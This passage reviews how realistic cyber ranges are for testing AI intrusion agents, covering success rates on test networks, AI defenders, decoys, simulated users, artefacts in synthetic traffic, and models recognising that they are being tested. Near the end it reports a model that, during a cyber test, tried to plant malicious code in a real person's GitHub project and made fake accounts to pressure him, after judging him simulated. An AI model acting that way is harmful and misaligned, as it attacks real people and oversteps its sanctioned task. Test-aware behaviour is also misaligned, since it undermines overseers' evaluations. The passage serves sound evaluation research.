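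They then tested four models without the instructions. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did best. It completed 55.7% of the routes when given the services to attack and their known flaws, 20.1% with only a map of the network, and 15.4% with only the starting address and the goal. This fits Ghanem's suspicion that exploration is the bottleneck, although naming a flaw may also help simply because the model has read about it before.

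Longer routes were harder too. Kimi-K3 captured the first target in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. About 87% of the runs that captured one target went on to capture the next. If that rate held for ten more targets, about a quarter of the runs that captured the third would capture the last.

The most useful experiment for judging RGCE compared the four network sizes, which ranged from about 7 visible machines to about 50. The attack route and the information given to the agent stayed the same, and only the surrounding machines and services changed.

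| Model | Success, about 7 machines | Success, about 50 machines | Median tool calls, about 7 machines | Median tool calls, about 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 104 | 177 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 110 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 114 | 198 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 70 | 106 |

Every model's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance with 287 routes at each size. The weakest model had the largest relative drop, losing a third of its successes, while Kimi-K3 lost about a sixth. All four also made 51% to 74% more tool calls.

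The time limit may explain part of the drop. Jiang and colleagues allowed an hour per run, and the median run on the largest networks took about an hour for three of the four models, so some agents probably ran out of time. But GPT-5.6-Luna's median there was only 35 minutes, and its score fell by almost as many points as the others' did. It may have ended runs early more often when there were more machines to sort through.

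The agents in this comparison also knew which services to attack. An agent without that information might lose far more time on the extra machines, so the experiment could understate the effect of a large network on a real intruder. The experiment also tested only the effect of having more machines to search. The added machines had no reported users, so it could not show whether user activity makes an attack easier, for example when someone stores a login on the wrong laptop.

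### Which layers are present

All four projects concentrate on the organisation's own systems, the third of the five layers of realism.

| Range | Network between organisations | Public services | Organisation's own systems | Users and traffic | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None reported | None reported | Small company network | None reported | None |
| Zero Energy | None reported | No cloud services | Three groups of well-secured Windows systems | No real users | None, only automatic protection |
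| AgentCyberRange | None reported | Web applications, tested separately | Company-like networks, mostly idle machines | None reported | AI defender in some networks |
| RangeFactory | None reported | None reported | Company-like networks of 7 to 50 machines | None reported | None reported |

The designers have said little about why they left out users, but their other choices suggest some good reasons, most clearly repeatability. Liu and colleagues reset their networks between runs, and Jiang and colleagues kept each attack route identical in all four sizes. Unpredictable users would have undermined that control, and scripted users would have required somebody to write and check scripts for every network.

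A dozen runs on each size of network could not reliably reveal a ten-point drop, but hundreds could. Jiang and colleagues could do hundreds because their networks were quick to build and each run lasted about an hour at most. Adding realistic employees to 1,148 networks would have taken much more work.

Simulated users can also make an attack harder to score. AISI's 32 steps work well for scoring if the agent follows the expected route. If a simulated accountant emailed a password that let the agent skip ten of those steps, AISI would have to decide whether to give credit for them. Zero Energy's single goal avoids this problem but gives less information about failed attempts.

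Sparse networks are therefore a sensible choice for comparing models or studying one difficulty at a time, but scores from different projects are still hard to compare because the projects handle refusals differently. Liu and colleagues left out 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons, Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards on Zero Energy. A cautious model would get a different score under each rule, even though its skill at intrusion was the same.

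AISI turned off several Windows protections on Zero Energy, including one that guards stored logins, because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only known flaws, arranged in a straight line, on networks made of containers, which are lightweight substitutes for virtual machines.

### From a test network to a real company

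Zero Energy is the best basis for predicting what an agent could do to a real company, because nobody planted a route for it. AISI tested whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself, and two models clearly could. But an attack on a well-run company would differ in several ways.

On Zero Energy, the agent already had a connection to the network, and the router mistake then let it skip the outer machines. Someone attacking a company from abroad has neither advantage and might spend days getting in, a stage the test largely left out.

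A real company's security team might also notice the agent and disconnect it, since the median run lasted 15 hours. On Zero Energy, endpoint protection could block a suspicious program, but no person or AI system investigated what had happened. An ordinary public user would also face the model's safeguards, though someone who stole the model or got around the safeguards would not. Zero Energy's software lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards, so a company with fully updated software would have closed some holes that were open in the test.

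Other differences would make a real attack easier. Zero Energy was small and had none of the forgotten servers and old accounts that accumulate in real organisations. It also followed many recommended practices that real companies neglect, and it had no employees to make mistakes. AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The network also had no cloud services, which could have made the test either easier or harder than a real attack. Most organisations now use cloud services, and the test gives little idea of how well the models would attack them.

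Evidence from outside AISI is mixed. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result if those targets had protections that Zero Energy lacked. Epoch AI describes an argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions but weaker evidence about ability, because safeguards and attackers' choices also affect how much damage follows a release. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that at least one AI model broke into a real company's working network without human direction in July 2026.

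It seems reasonable to expect GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, to take over many ordinary company networks if it is already inside and nobody is watching. Zero Energy provides much less support for expecting this at a company with a good security team.

An agent's failure on a test network is no easier to generalize to real networks than a success. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but many companies have weaker security, so its failure there should not reassure them. Its score on a poorly maintained network would be more relevant to their risk.

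### When an agent always wins

A test has a ceiling effect when the best candidates all score at or near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, which makes them look almost equal. On Zero Energy, a harder test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

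Zero Energy now has the same problem. Its success rate cannot distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, or either from a stronger model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also announces plans to test other developers' models. If those models succeed every time too, the success rate will not rank any of the models tested.

A perfect score from a dozen runs doesn't show that an agent never fails. An agent that fails one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.9^12). GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are weaker evidence still, because they cover only the runs that finished. If any run stopped because the agent was in difficulty, the agent's true success rate would be lower.

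Researchers can build a harder range, but Zero Energy took five months to build and agents reached its ceiling right away. They can also keep the range and measure something else, such as time or cost, which still clearly separate the two winners. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over a third of the hours and about two fifths of the money that the other winner did.

The length of an attack would matter a good deal if defenders were monitoring the network. If a security team had, to pick an arbitrary figure, a 5% chance of catching an intruder in any given hour, a 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time. A faster agent might also be easier to detect, but two agents with identical scores on an unmonitored range could still perform very differently on a monitored one.

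Noise, meaning how much suspicious activity the agent causes, is another useful measure. Researchers can count failed logins, security alerts and visits to traps even when nobody responds to them. Liu and colleagues found that agents, including those that had adapted well to protective software, repeatedly set off traps and left warnings in the logs. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's separate evasion tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the evasion tests would not have revealed the difference between these two models that Zero Energy did.

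GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect success rate on Zero Energy also limits what researchers could learn by adding background activity. If AISI added simulated staff and the agent still won all 12 runs, the success rate would not show whether the staff had helped or hindered it. The median time might, if AISI used the same budget for both versions and fixed the router mistake in both. To detect an effect on the success rate, researchers would need a network that the agent beats only about half the time, as Kimi-K3 did on RangeFactory's networks.

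## AI agents on networks with users, defenders or decoys

Several experiments have put AI intrusion agents on networks with more activity than The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Most changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the result. No published experiment appears to have run the same AI intrusion agent on the same network with and without simulated users or background traffic. That comparison is the main missing evidence, and the other experiments only partly make up for its absence.

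### A live university network

Real networks already have users, old equipment and forgotten passwords, so nobody has to simulate them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to look for weaknesses in their systems. They used the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a student's account and worked for about ten hours.

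Lin and colleagues also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that investigate several machines at the same time. They ran one version that used only GPT-5 and another that used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The mixed version came second among the 15 people and agents that found anything, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 vulnerabilities, of which 9 were real, while eight of the professionals submitted no false alarms. The ranking gave extra points for serious and technically difficult findings, but the agent would still have come third by number of valid findings.

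The GPT-5 version came seventh, and 5 of its 11 submissions were false alarms. It cost $18 an hour to run. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the average pay of an American penetration tester. Neither figure includes pay for the researcher who watched each agent throughout and could stop it.

Some of ARTEMIS's difficulties came from the variety of equipment on a real network. Eight of the professionals found that they could take control of a Windows computer through a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported minor faults in the same tool and moved on. It also reported some failed logins as successes, because the website returned an ordinary page after them.

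The variety sometimes helped ARTEMIS too. One old server used such outdated encryption that the professionals' browsers refused to load its page, and they gave up, but ARTEMIS got in from a command line. The network's size also suited ARTEMIS because it could run up to eight investigations at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

GPT-5's results with two agent programs, ARTEMIS and the older CyAgent, differed much more on a live university network than on capture-the-flag challenges. On Cybench, a set of such challenges, it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. This larger gap may not be due to the network being real. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, so a large artificial network with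 ten hours of work on it might have separated the two programs equally well.

The study did not compare the network with a plainer copy, and its users and defenders could not behave normally. Lin and colleagues banned phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files) to protect the staff and students. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The users' habits still mattered, since some professionals got in with weak or unchanged default passwords. An emulated network could also allow phishing, because an agent can send a simulated employee a phishing email without harming anyone.

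### Defenders that respond during the attack

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers worked.

The first experiments used two open-source test networks and gave the attacker an hour to collect hidden strings, called flags. On a network of 6 machines, the attacker found all 6 flags with no defender, 4 with a defender guarding one machine, and none with defenders guarding every machine. On a network of 30 machines, it found 20 flags with no defender, 18 to 21 with one machine guarded, and none with every machine guarded.

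The defenders got their perfect result on the larger network by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company could not work like that, but this network had no staff trying to reach the servers, and the score did not count lost service. Simulated users would have made the disruption obvious.

The researchers then moved to two more complex ranges from a commercial provider. One imitated a technology company. The other was a military exercise that imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency.

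| Network | Defender | Attacker's time | Machines captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military exercise | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The military sessions differed greatly in length, which makes the defenders' apparently complete victory less convincing. The attacker captured only three machines in the first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, so three against zero is a fairer comparison for alias2-mini than 16 against zero. In addition, alias2-mini mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own computer and never detected the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credited the result mainly to protections the network already had, such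 as strong passwords.

The Opus 4.6 defender did more. On the military network, it noticed the attack after 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. On the company network, it roughly tripled the time the attacker needed, although the attacker still gained control of the company's accounts. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence, because an earlier undefended session had also ended at 6 after some workstations crashed. Each combination had only one defended run, so luck could explain much of these results.

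The defender started half an hour before the attacker, with a map of the network and the administrators' passwords, and used the time to strengthen the systems. Adding the defender therefore meant that the attacker faced both a watchful opponent and a better-secured network. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a third version of the test, in which the defender secures the network and leaves before the attack begins.

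A defender can also give an attacker something new to use. On the company network, Opus 4.6, the defender, changed the staff's passwords, and the monitoring system recorded its commands, including a new administrator password. Opus 4.6 had not changed the monitoring system's factory password, so the attacker logged in and read the record.

### How soon a defender notices

The number of machines captured is a poor measure of stealth, because a defender can notice an intruder and still fail to stop it. In *Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up on the same two commercial ranges, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) also recorded how long the defender took to notice the attack. They told Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-backed hacking groups and ran each imitation once against each defender on each range, for 20 runs.

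Detection took from 8 minutes to more than two hours after the attacker's first visible action. Three attackers escaped detection. One of them, imitating North Korea's Lazarus Group, took over the whole company's accounts in 84 minutes. But on the military network, alias2-mini failed to notice an attacker that made more than 80,000 password guesses and captured nothing. A low detection rate can therefore reflect a careless defender as much as a stealthy agent, so a test that compares agents needs to use the same defender for all of them.

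The choice of defender also affected how far the attackers got. On the company network, the attackers captured an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended it and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. Balassone and colleagues counted all ten company runs as successful attacks, although in one the attacker reached only two firewalls. They did not repeat the runs without a defender, so the only undefended comparison comes from the earlier work.

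The attackers in these experiments were noisy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their agent to be stealthy, but its scans and password guesses produced thousands of alerts. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, the think tank IAPS expects AI agents' attacks to become much harder to detect than traditional ones. That forecast could still be right, since Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models and a noisy agent today is weak evidence about later ones.

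Detection scores are harder to find in tests by government institutes. AISI could not score detection on The Last Ones or Zero Energy because nobody was monitoring those networks. Irregular's evasion tests come closer to measuring detection, but they do not show how long a security team would take to notice a complete attack.

The detection times may also be too favourable to the defenders. The two commercial ranges had staff accounts but apparently no simulated staff using them, so almost any failed login was suspicious. In a real company, a failed login may just mean that an employee has forgotten a password.

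### False alarms from ordinary users

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* measured how simulated users affect defenders by switching the users on and off on a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The attacker, Lore, is an automated tool that uses machine learning and fixed rules to choose from a menu of actions. It is not a language model. Each run lasted two hours and started from the same saved state.

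The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from the network. They lost points for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine they disabled themselves, with larger penalties for more important machines. The table shows the average number of points they lost when Lore followed the fastest route to its target. Each combination had roughly eight runs.

| Defender | Losses from attack, no users | Losses from attack, with users | Losses from defence, no users | Losses from defence, with users |
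|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 931 | 1,479 | 3,790 | 8,046 |
| AI defender | 816 | 1,435 | 5,491 | 11,770 |
| AI defender trained with false alarms | 1,673 | 1,655 | 1,541 | 4,157 |

The users roughly doubled the rate of false alarms, and every defender disabled more healthy machines as a result. Lore did over 50% more damage against two of the three defenders when users were present. The researchers suggested that Lore had more time to act while the defenders dealt with false alarms.

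Five people with experience reading security logs also tried the task, always with users present. They were much better at ignoring false alarms and had the lowest total losses of any defender. But they did slightly worse than doing nothing when Lore took the fastest route, because that attack threatened few valuable machines and disabling anything carried a large penalty.

This is good evidence that users can change the outcome when someone is defending the network. The comparison was clean because the researchers chose at random whether each run had users. They also randomly varied Lore's strategy and which minor machines were present, but removing machines made no significant difference.

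The type of traffic matters as well as the amount. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, researchers at the defence company Thales ran scripted attacks alongside five simulated users. They trained a neural network to classify the resulting connections as harmless or as one of four malicious types. It recognised nearly all the attempts to move between machines or copy data out when they tested it on the same kind of traffic.

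The researchers then changed the traffic. In one version, web browsers kept looking up an outside address for sending usage data, which the isolated network could not answer. These lookups made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 connections. The researchers reported that detection collapsed when they moved a trained detector to traffic with a different mix of protocols.

They described even minor changes as enough to cause this, but the two versions differed substantially. UDP made up about 90% of traffic in the version with the failed lookups, compared with 20% in the original, and the share of malicious connections fell from 9% to 1%. The experiment shows that a detector's score on one artificial network may not carry over to another. It included no AI intruder, so it cannot show whether an agent would have benefited. It also shows builders of isolated ranges that ordinary software can produce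 very unusual traffic when the outside services it expects are missing.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake machine, file or login that no legitimate user needs. It looks like part of the background, but defenders put it there to waste an intruder's time or to raise an alarm when someone accesses it.

Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025), in *Perry*, tested decoys against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now a very old model. The agent stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them, ten for each of three decoy arrangements. This is only suggestive evidence that decoys stopped the agent, because if they had no effect, there would still be about a 6% chance of both successes falling among the runs without decoys.

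The evidence that the decoys distracted the agent is much stronger. The agent directed about 90% of its commands at decoys in every arrangement. Two of the arrangements did not respond to the attacker at all, so the decoys absorbed its effort even without an active defence.

Decoys may work less well against an intruder who already knows the network. Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers. One arrangement of decoys delayed an attacker imitating the 2017 data theft from the credit agency Equifax by 49%, but delayed an attacker with prior knowledge of the network by only about 2.5%.

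One weakness of many decoy experiments is that they do not compare decoys with ordinary security improvements. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, did so on a small imitation of an online records service. One page of the service leaked a working key to the records. Ghifiardi ran a small open-weight model 20 times on each of three versions:

| Version | Leaking page | Runs with records stolen | Runs in which the service cut off the agent |
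|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gives the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired, with a decoy | Gives a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Repairing the page alone prevented every theft, leaving none for the decoy to prevent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether decoys would prevent thefts on a service that still had a flaw. The decoys did identify the intruder, which the repair alone could not do. In a separate trial, a larger model used the real key and ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the service, perhaps because it had no reason to look further.

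Ghifiardi also found that a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used a fake one it found instead, so the service cut it off. Defenders usually assume that anyone who touches a decoy is an intruder, but that assumption is less safe if some users are AI agents. This problem could become more common as companies give AI agents ordinary office work. These were small trials by one researcher with small models, so stronger agents may behave differently.

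Newer decoys, such as the one described in *AgentTrap* (2026), change their responses during an attack. Its designers tested that decoy against eight agents on a website with one real flaw and one decoy page. Such a decoy is closer to an active defender than to background. It may also not need to fool the agent completely. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

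### Does the background matter if nobody is watching?

One view is that background activity matters little without a defender, because nobody is looking for the intruder that ordinary web browsing might hide. Such browsing also doesn't create or fix server flaws.

The Swedish experiment supports this view. With no defender, adding users changed the losses from Lore's attack by less than 1% when Lore took the fastest route and by just over 1% when it explored more widely. Both differences were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

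However, Lore is a poor substitute for a language model here. When it took the fastest route, it was configured to ignore the machines elsewhere. Its published description does not suggest that it reads employees' emails or documents to look for passwords, as a language model can. The experiment shows that users made no difference to an attacker that was unlikely to take advantage of them.

The opposing view is that users matter even on an unwatched network, because their logins and habits help an intruder. The undefended runs by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give this some support. Opus 4.6 moved between machines almost entirely using logins, including unchanged factory passwords, reused passwords and passwords left in files. On the military network, one shared administrator password opened six machines. People's habits leave such weaknesses in real organisations.

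But the range's designers had planted those passwords in advance, and the attacker found them without any simulated staff at work. A test can therefore include many effects of human carelessness on an idle network. Its designers need to create believable files, accounts and shortcuts, which is a different task from generating traffic.

Some opportunities for attack depend on active users. On the military network, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, but there was nobody to open them or to leave a new login on a staff computer during the attack. A test without this kind of user activity could underestimate an agent that is good at deceiving people or waiting for an opportunity.

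The background can also hinder an agent on an unwatched network. All four models in the RangeFactory experiment succeeded less often when the researchers added more machines, and Singer's decoys took up most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's commands. Without a defender, traffic that merely passes by seems unlikely to matter, but extra machines, stored passwords and people who answer emails probably do.

Researchers could test whether background realism matters by running one agent, with the same budget each time, on three versions of a network with the same machines and flaws. The first would have no trace of staff. The second would have their files, accounts and stored logins but no activity, and the third would add simulated staff at work. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the files, accounts and logins, and comparing the last two would show the effect of staff activity. Repeating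 all three with a defender would show how much the results depend on someone watching the network.

The number of runs needed would depend on the size of the effect. If the agent succeeded half the time on one version, researchers would need about 40 runs on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80% success. For a rise to 60%, they would need about 390. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 390 runs would cost about $66,000 for each version. They would take more than eight months if done one after another, so the range would have to run many copies of the network at once.

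## How artificial networks give themselves away to detectors and to AI models

Simulated staff add activity to a test network, but they can also introduce artefacts. The best-documented case is more than 25 years old and involves detectors, programs that look for attacks in network traffic. Some detectors appeared to recognise attacks but were actually picking up differences between the machines that produced the attacks and those that produced the normal traffic. Language models now detect oddities in test environments too, though they often misinterpret them.

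### The Lincoln Laboratory evaluations

In 1998 and 1999 MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the American military's research agency. The laboratory needed recordings of traffic it knew to be malicious or harmless, and it wanted to share them widely. Real traffic would have contained private emails and passwords, so the laboratory invented an air force base called Eyrie and generated the base's traffic.

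*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test network where software simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing websites and logging in to other computers. A modified version of Linux made a few machines look like thousands. The laboratory matched the amount of traffic and the mix of services to measurements from a small air force base.

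In 1999 the participants received three weeks of recordings for training, two of them free of attacks. They then ran their detectors on two more weeks, which contained about 200 attacks of 58 types. Eight organisations entered 18 detectors, most of which raised fewer than ten false alarms a day. The recordings became a standard benchmark, and more than 90 sites downloaded at least part of the 1998 set.

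### McHugh's critique

In November 2000 McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had never shown that its traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. The laboratory said its traffic resembled that of real bases but published little of its evidence.

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector examines a million events, including 20 attacks. If it catches all 20 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other events, the person on duty has to pick out the 20 real alarms from about 1,000 false ones. Small inaccuracies in a test's background traffic can therefore make a useless detector look practical.

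McHugh gave reasons to suspect such an error. Real traffic contains a lot of "crud", harmless but malformed messages from badly written software, and there was no sign that the laboratory had included any. The simulated base also had little traffic. On four days of the 1998 recordings, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. Lippmann and colleagues wrote that their volumes were representative of the base they had measured. Even if they were, a detector that rarely raises false alarms at a base with little traffic could still raise far too many at a busier one.

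McHugh did not claim to prove that the artificial traffic distorted the results. Many good experiments use contrived conditions, but McHugh thought the experimenters had to show that the conditions did not affect the outcome, for example with a small pilot study. This is a reasonable standard for RGCE too, since its builders required realistic traffic but published no test of whether they had achieved it.

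The laboratory does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged that the low false alarm rates might be due to the traffic's low volume and fairly constant mix, and they planned to check the rates on a live network. But Haines, Rossey and Lippmann still called the background traffic realistic in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, a later paper about the laboratory's next test bed.

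### A detector that reads one number

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) made the comparison with real traffic that McHugh had found missing. Their first detector was so simple that it should have been useless. It looks at one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection. It records which values occur during training, then raises an alarm at any other value.

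One of the bytes they tried was the "time to live" (TTL). The sender sets this number, perhaps to 128, and each router on the way subtracts 1. A router that reaches zero discards the packet, so lost packets cannot circulate forever. The TTL should be almost no help in finding attacks, but on the 1999 recordings it worked well:

1. In the attack-free weeks, packets had only 9 different TTL values.
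2. The laboratory had sent the attacks and the background traffic from different physical machines, which is probably why many attack packets arrived with a TTL one lower than the background packets. Several attacks had values of 126 or 253, which never occurred in training.
3. The detector caught 24 of the 177 attacks visible in the test recordings, with only 4 false alarms in two weeks.
4. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, one hour of real traffic for each hour of simulated traffic, in both training and testing.
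5. The same detector now caught 5 attacks and raised 43 false alarms.

Although the attacks had not changed, the detector had gone from catching six attacks for every false alarm to raising almost nine false alarms for every attack it caught.

The mixture contains every value that appears in either the simulated or the real traffic, so its number of different values is at least the larger of the two counts and at most their sum. The real traffic had 177 TTL values and the simulated traffic had 9, so the two full recordings together would have between 177 and 186. With so many normal values, a packet that arrives with a TTL of 126 is much less likely to stand out.

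Another version of the detector, which looked at part of the sender's address, did even better at first. It caught 79 attacks (45%), which would have been competitive with the best detectors in the 1999 evaluation. Once Mahoney and Chan added the real traffic, it caught none. Only 29 outside addresses had connected to the simulated base in the attack-free weeks, so any new address looked suspicious. The university server had connections from 24,924 addresses, almost half of which appeared only once. New addresses are normal on a public website, so they aren't a useful sign of an attack.

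### The same problem in full detectors

Mahoney and Chan also tested five more serious detectors, four of which they had developed. They judged a detection plausible if the feature that triggered it had a sensible connection to the attack. The table shows the results for those four, each limited to 100 false alarms.

| Detector | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | Of which plausible | Attacks caught, mixed traffic | Of which plausible |
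|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Every detector caught fewer attacks on the mixed traffic, but a larger share of the detections had plausible reasons. LERAD, for example, had caught 26 attacks because the sender addresses were unfamiliar, and it now missed all of them. It still caught 25 attacks for plausible reasons, so only part of its success on the simulated traffic was an artifact of the simulation.

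Mahoney and Chan were criticising their own earlier results, which makes their conclusion more credible. However, their real traffic came from a single server and was three years newer than the simulated traffic. It also contained some real attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests, which could have hidden some of the simulated attacks. These limitations make the size of the drop uncertain, but they don't explain why the attack packets had different TTLs.

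The same artefact could expose an AI agent on RGCE. If the agent's attack machine were one router further from the hospital than the machines that simulate patients, a defender's software could pick out the agent by its TTL. The agent would then look worse at hiding than it was. Jamk's 2015 generator could avoid this for its own attacks, because the same machine could produce both normal and malicious traffic, but that would not help an agent that attacks from a separate machine. The organisers could check for the problem with fairly little effort by running a one-byte detector on the range's traffic before the test.

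### What a person would miss

A person using the simulated base's computers would not have noticed any of this, because browsers and mail programs do not display TTLs. Even a defender who opened individual web requests would probably have found nothing wrong, because the problem is visible only across thousands of requests. In the simulated traffic, the field that identifies a visitor's software had only 5 different values, all versions of two browsers. Mahoney and Chan counted 807 in the real traffic, where they also found misspelled headings such as "Connnection".

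Traffic that passes a software check can still look fake to a human reader. Lincoln Laboratory generated some of its emails from statistics on how often one English word follows another. A program that counts word pairs would not flag such an email, but a person would probably recognize it as nonsense within a sentence or two.

An AI agent can read a simulated nurse's emails and notice that they make no sense, and it can write a short program to measure whether the nurse sends one exactly every ten minutes. So asking participants whether an exercise felt realistic is not enough, and neither is checking that the traffic has the right statistics. The sparse networks in most AI tests give an agent little content to read or traffic to measure. RGCE would give it much more of both, which could make the range more convincing or just give the agent more chances to find a mistake.

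### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness, in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked nine models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of a model working as an agent.

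Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and 12 models. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions that the researchers had selected to suit that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts were different, but each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

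Li and colleagues had six models rate how test-like transcripts of their own and each other's ordinary use seemed. None of the transcripts came from tests, so the model that wrote them should not have affected the ratings, but it explained about 11% of the variation. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. Some of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests may therefore be an ability to recognise a writing style, much as the 1999 detectors recognised a machine.

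These scores also measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which it might never do unprompted while working. Developers and outside testers look for unprompted recognition in the model's reasoning, the text it generates before acting. Li and colleagues cite the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed the model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with this awareness. This is good evidence that recognition can affect what a model does, but neither the transcripts nor the experiments involved network intrusion.

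### Clues that models cited in cyber tests

The UK's AISI has studied the question in cyber tests, following an incident in one of its own. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, during an AISI cyber test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge of the project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

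They then replayed the incident safely and ran eight models through 100 similar scenarios. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had already used the same kind of scenario to test OpenAI's models in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In these tests, the models typed commands and another language model made up the results, with no cyber range involved.

The table lists some of the clues the models cited. The first two come from questions about the July incident, and the others from the simulated scenarios.

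| Model | Clue | Model's conclusion | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | The maintainer was a planted character | The maintainer was a real person |
| Mythos 5 | A machine on the range contacted GitHub every minute or two | The maintainer was a program on the range | The maintainer was a real person |
| Mythos 5 | GitHub's certificate came from a genuine authority | This was the real GitHub | GitHub was simulated |
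| GPT-6 Astra | An online puzzle meant to keep out bots had a bug in its code | The simulation contained an error | The bug existed |
| GPT-6 Astra | A file's fingerprint had 63 characters instead of 64 | The fingerprint was probably fake | It had 64 characters |

The models were clearly looking for signs of artificiality, but they did not judge it reliably. Mythos 5 mistook a real person for a simulation and a simulated website for the real one. In another run, it did decide that GitHub was a fake, despite the certificate.

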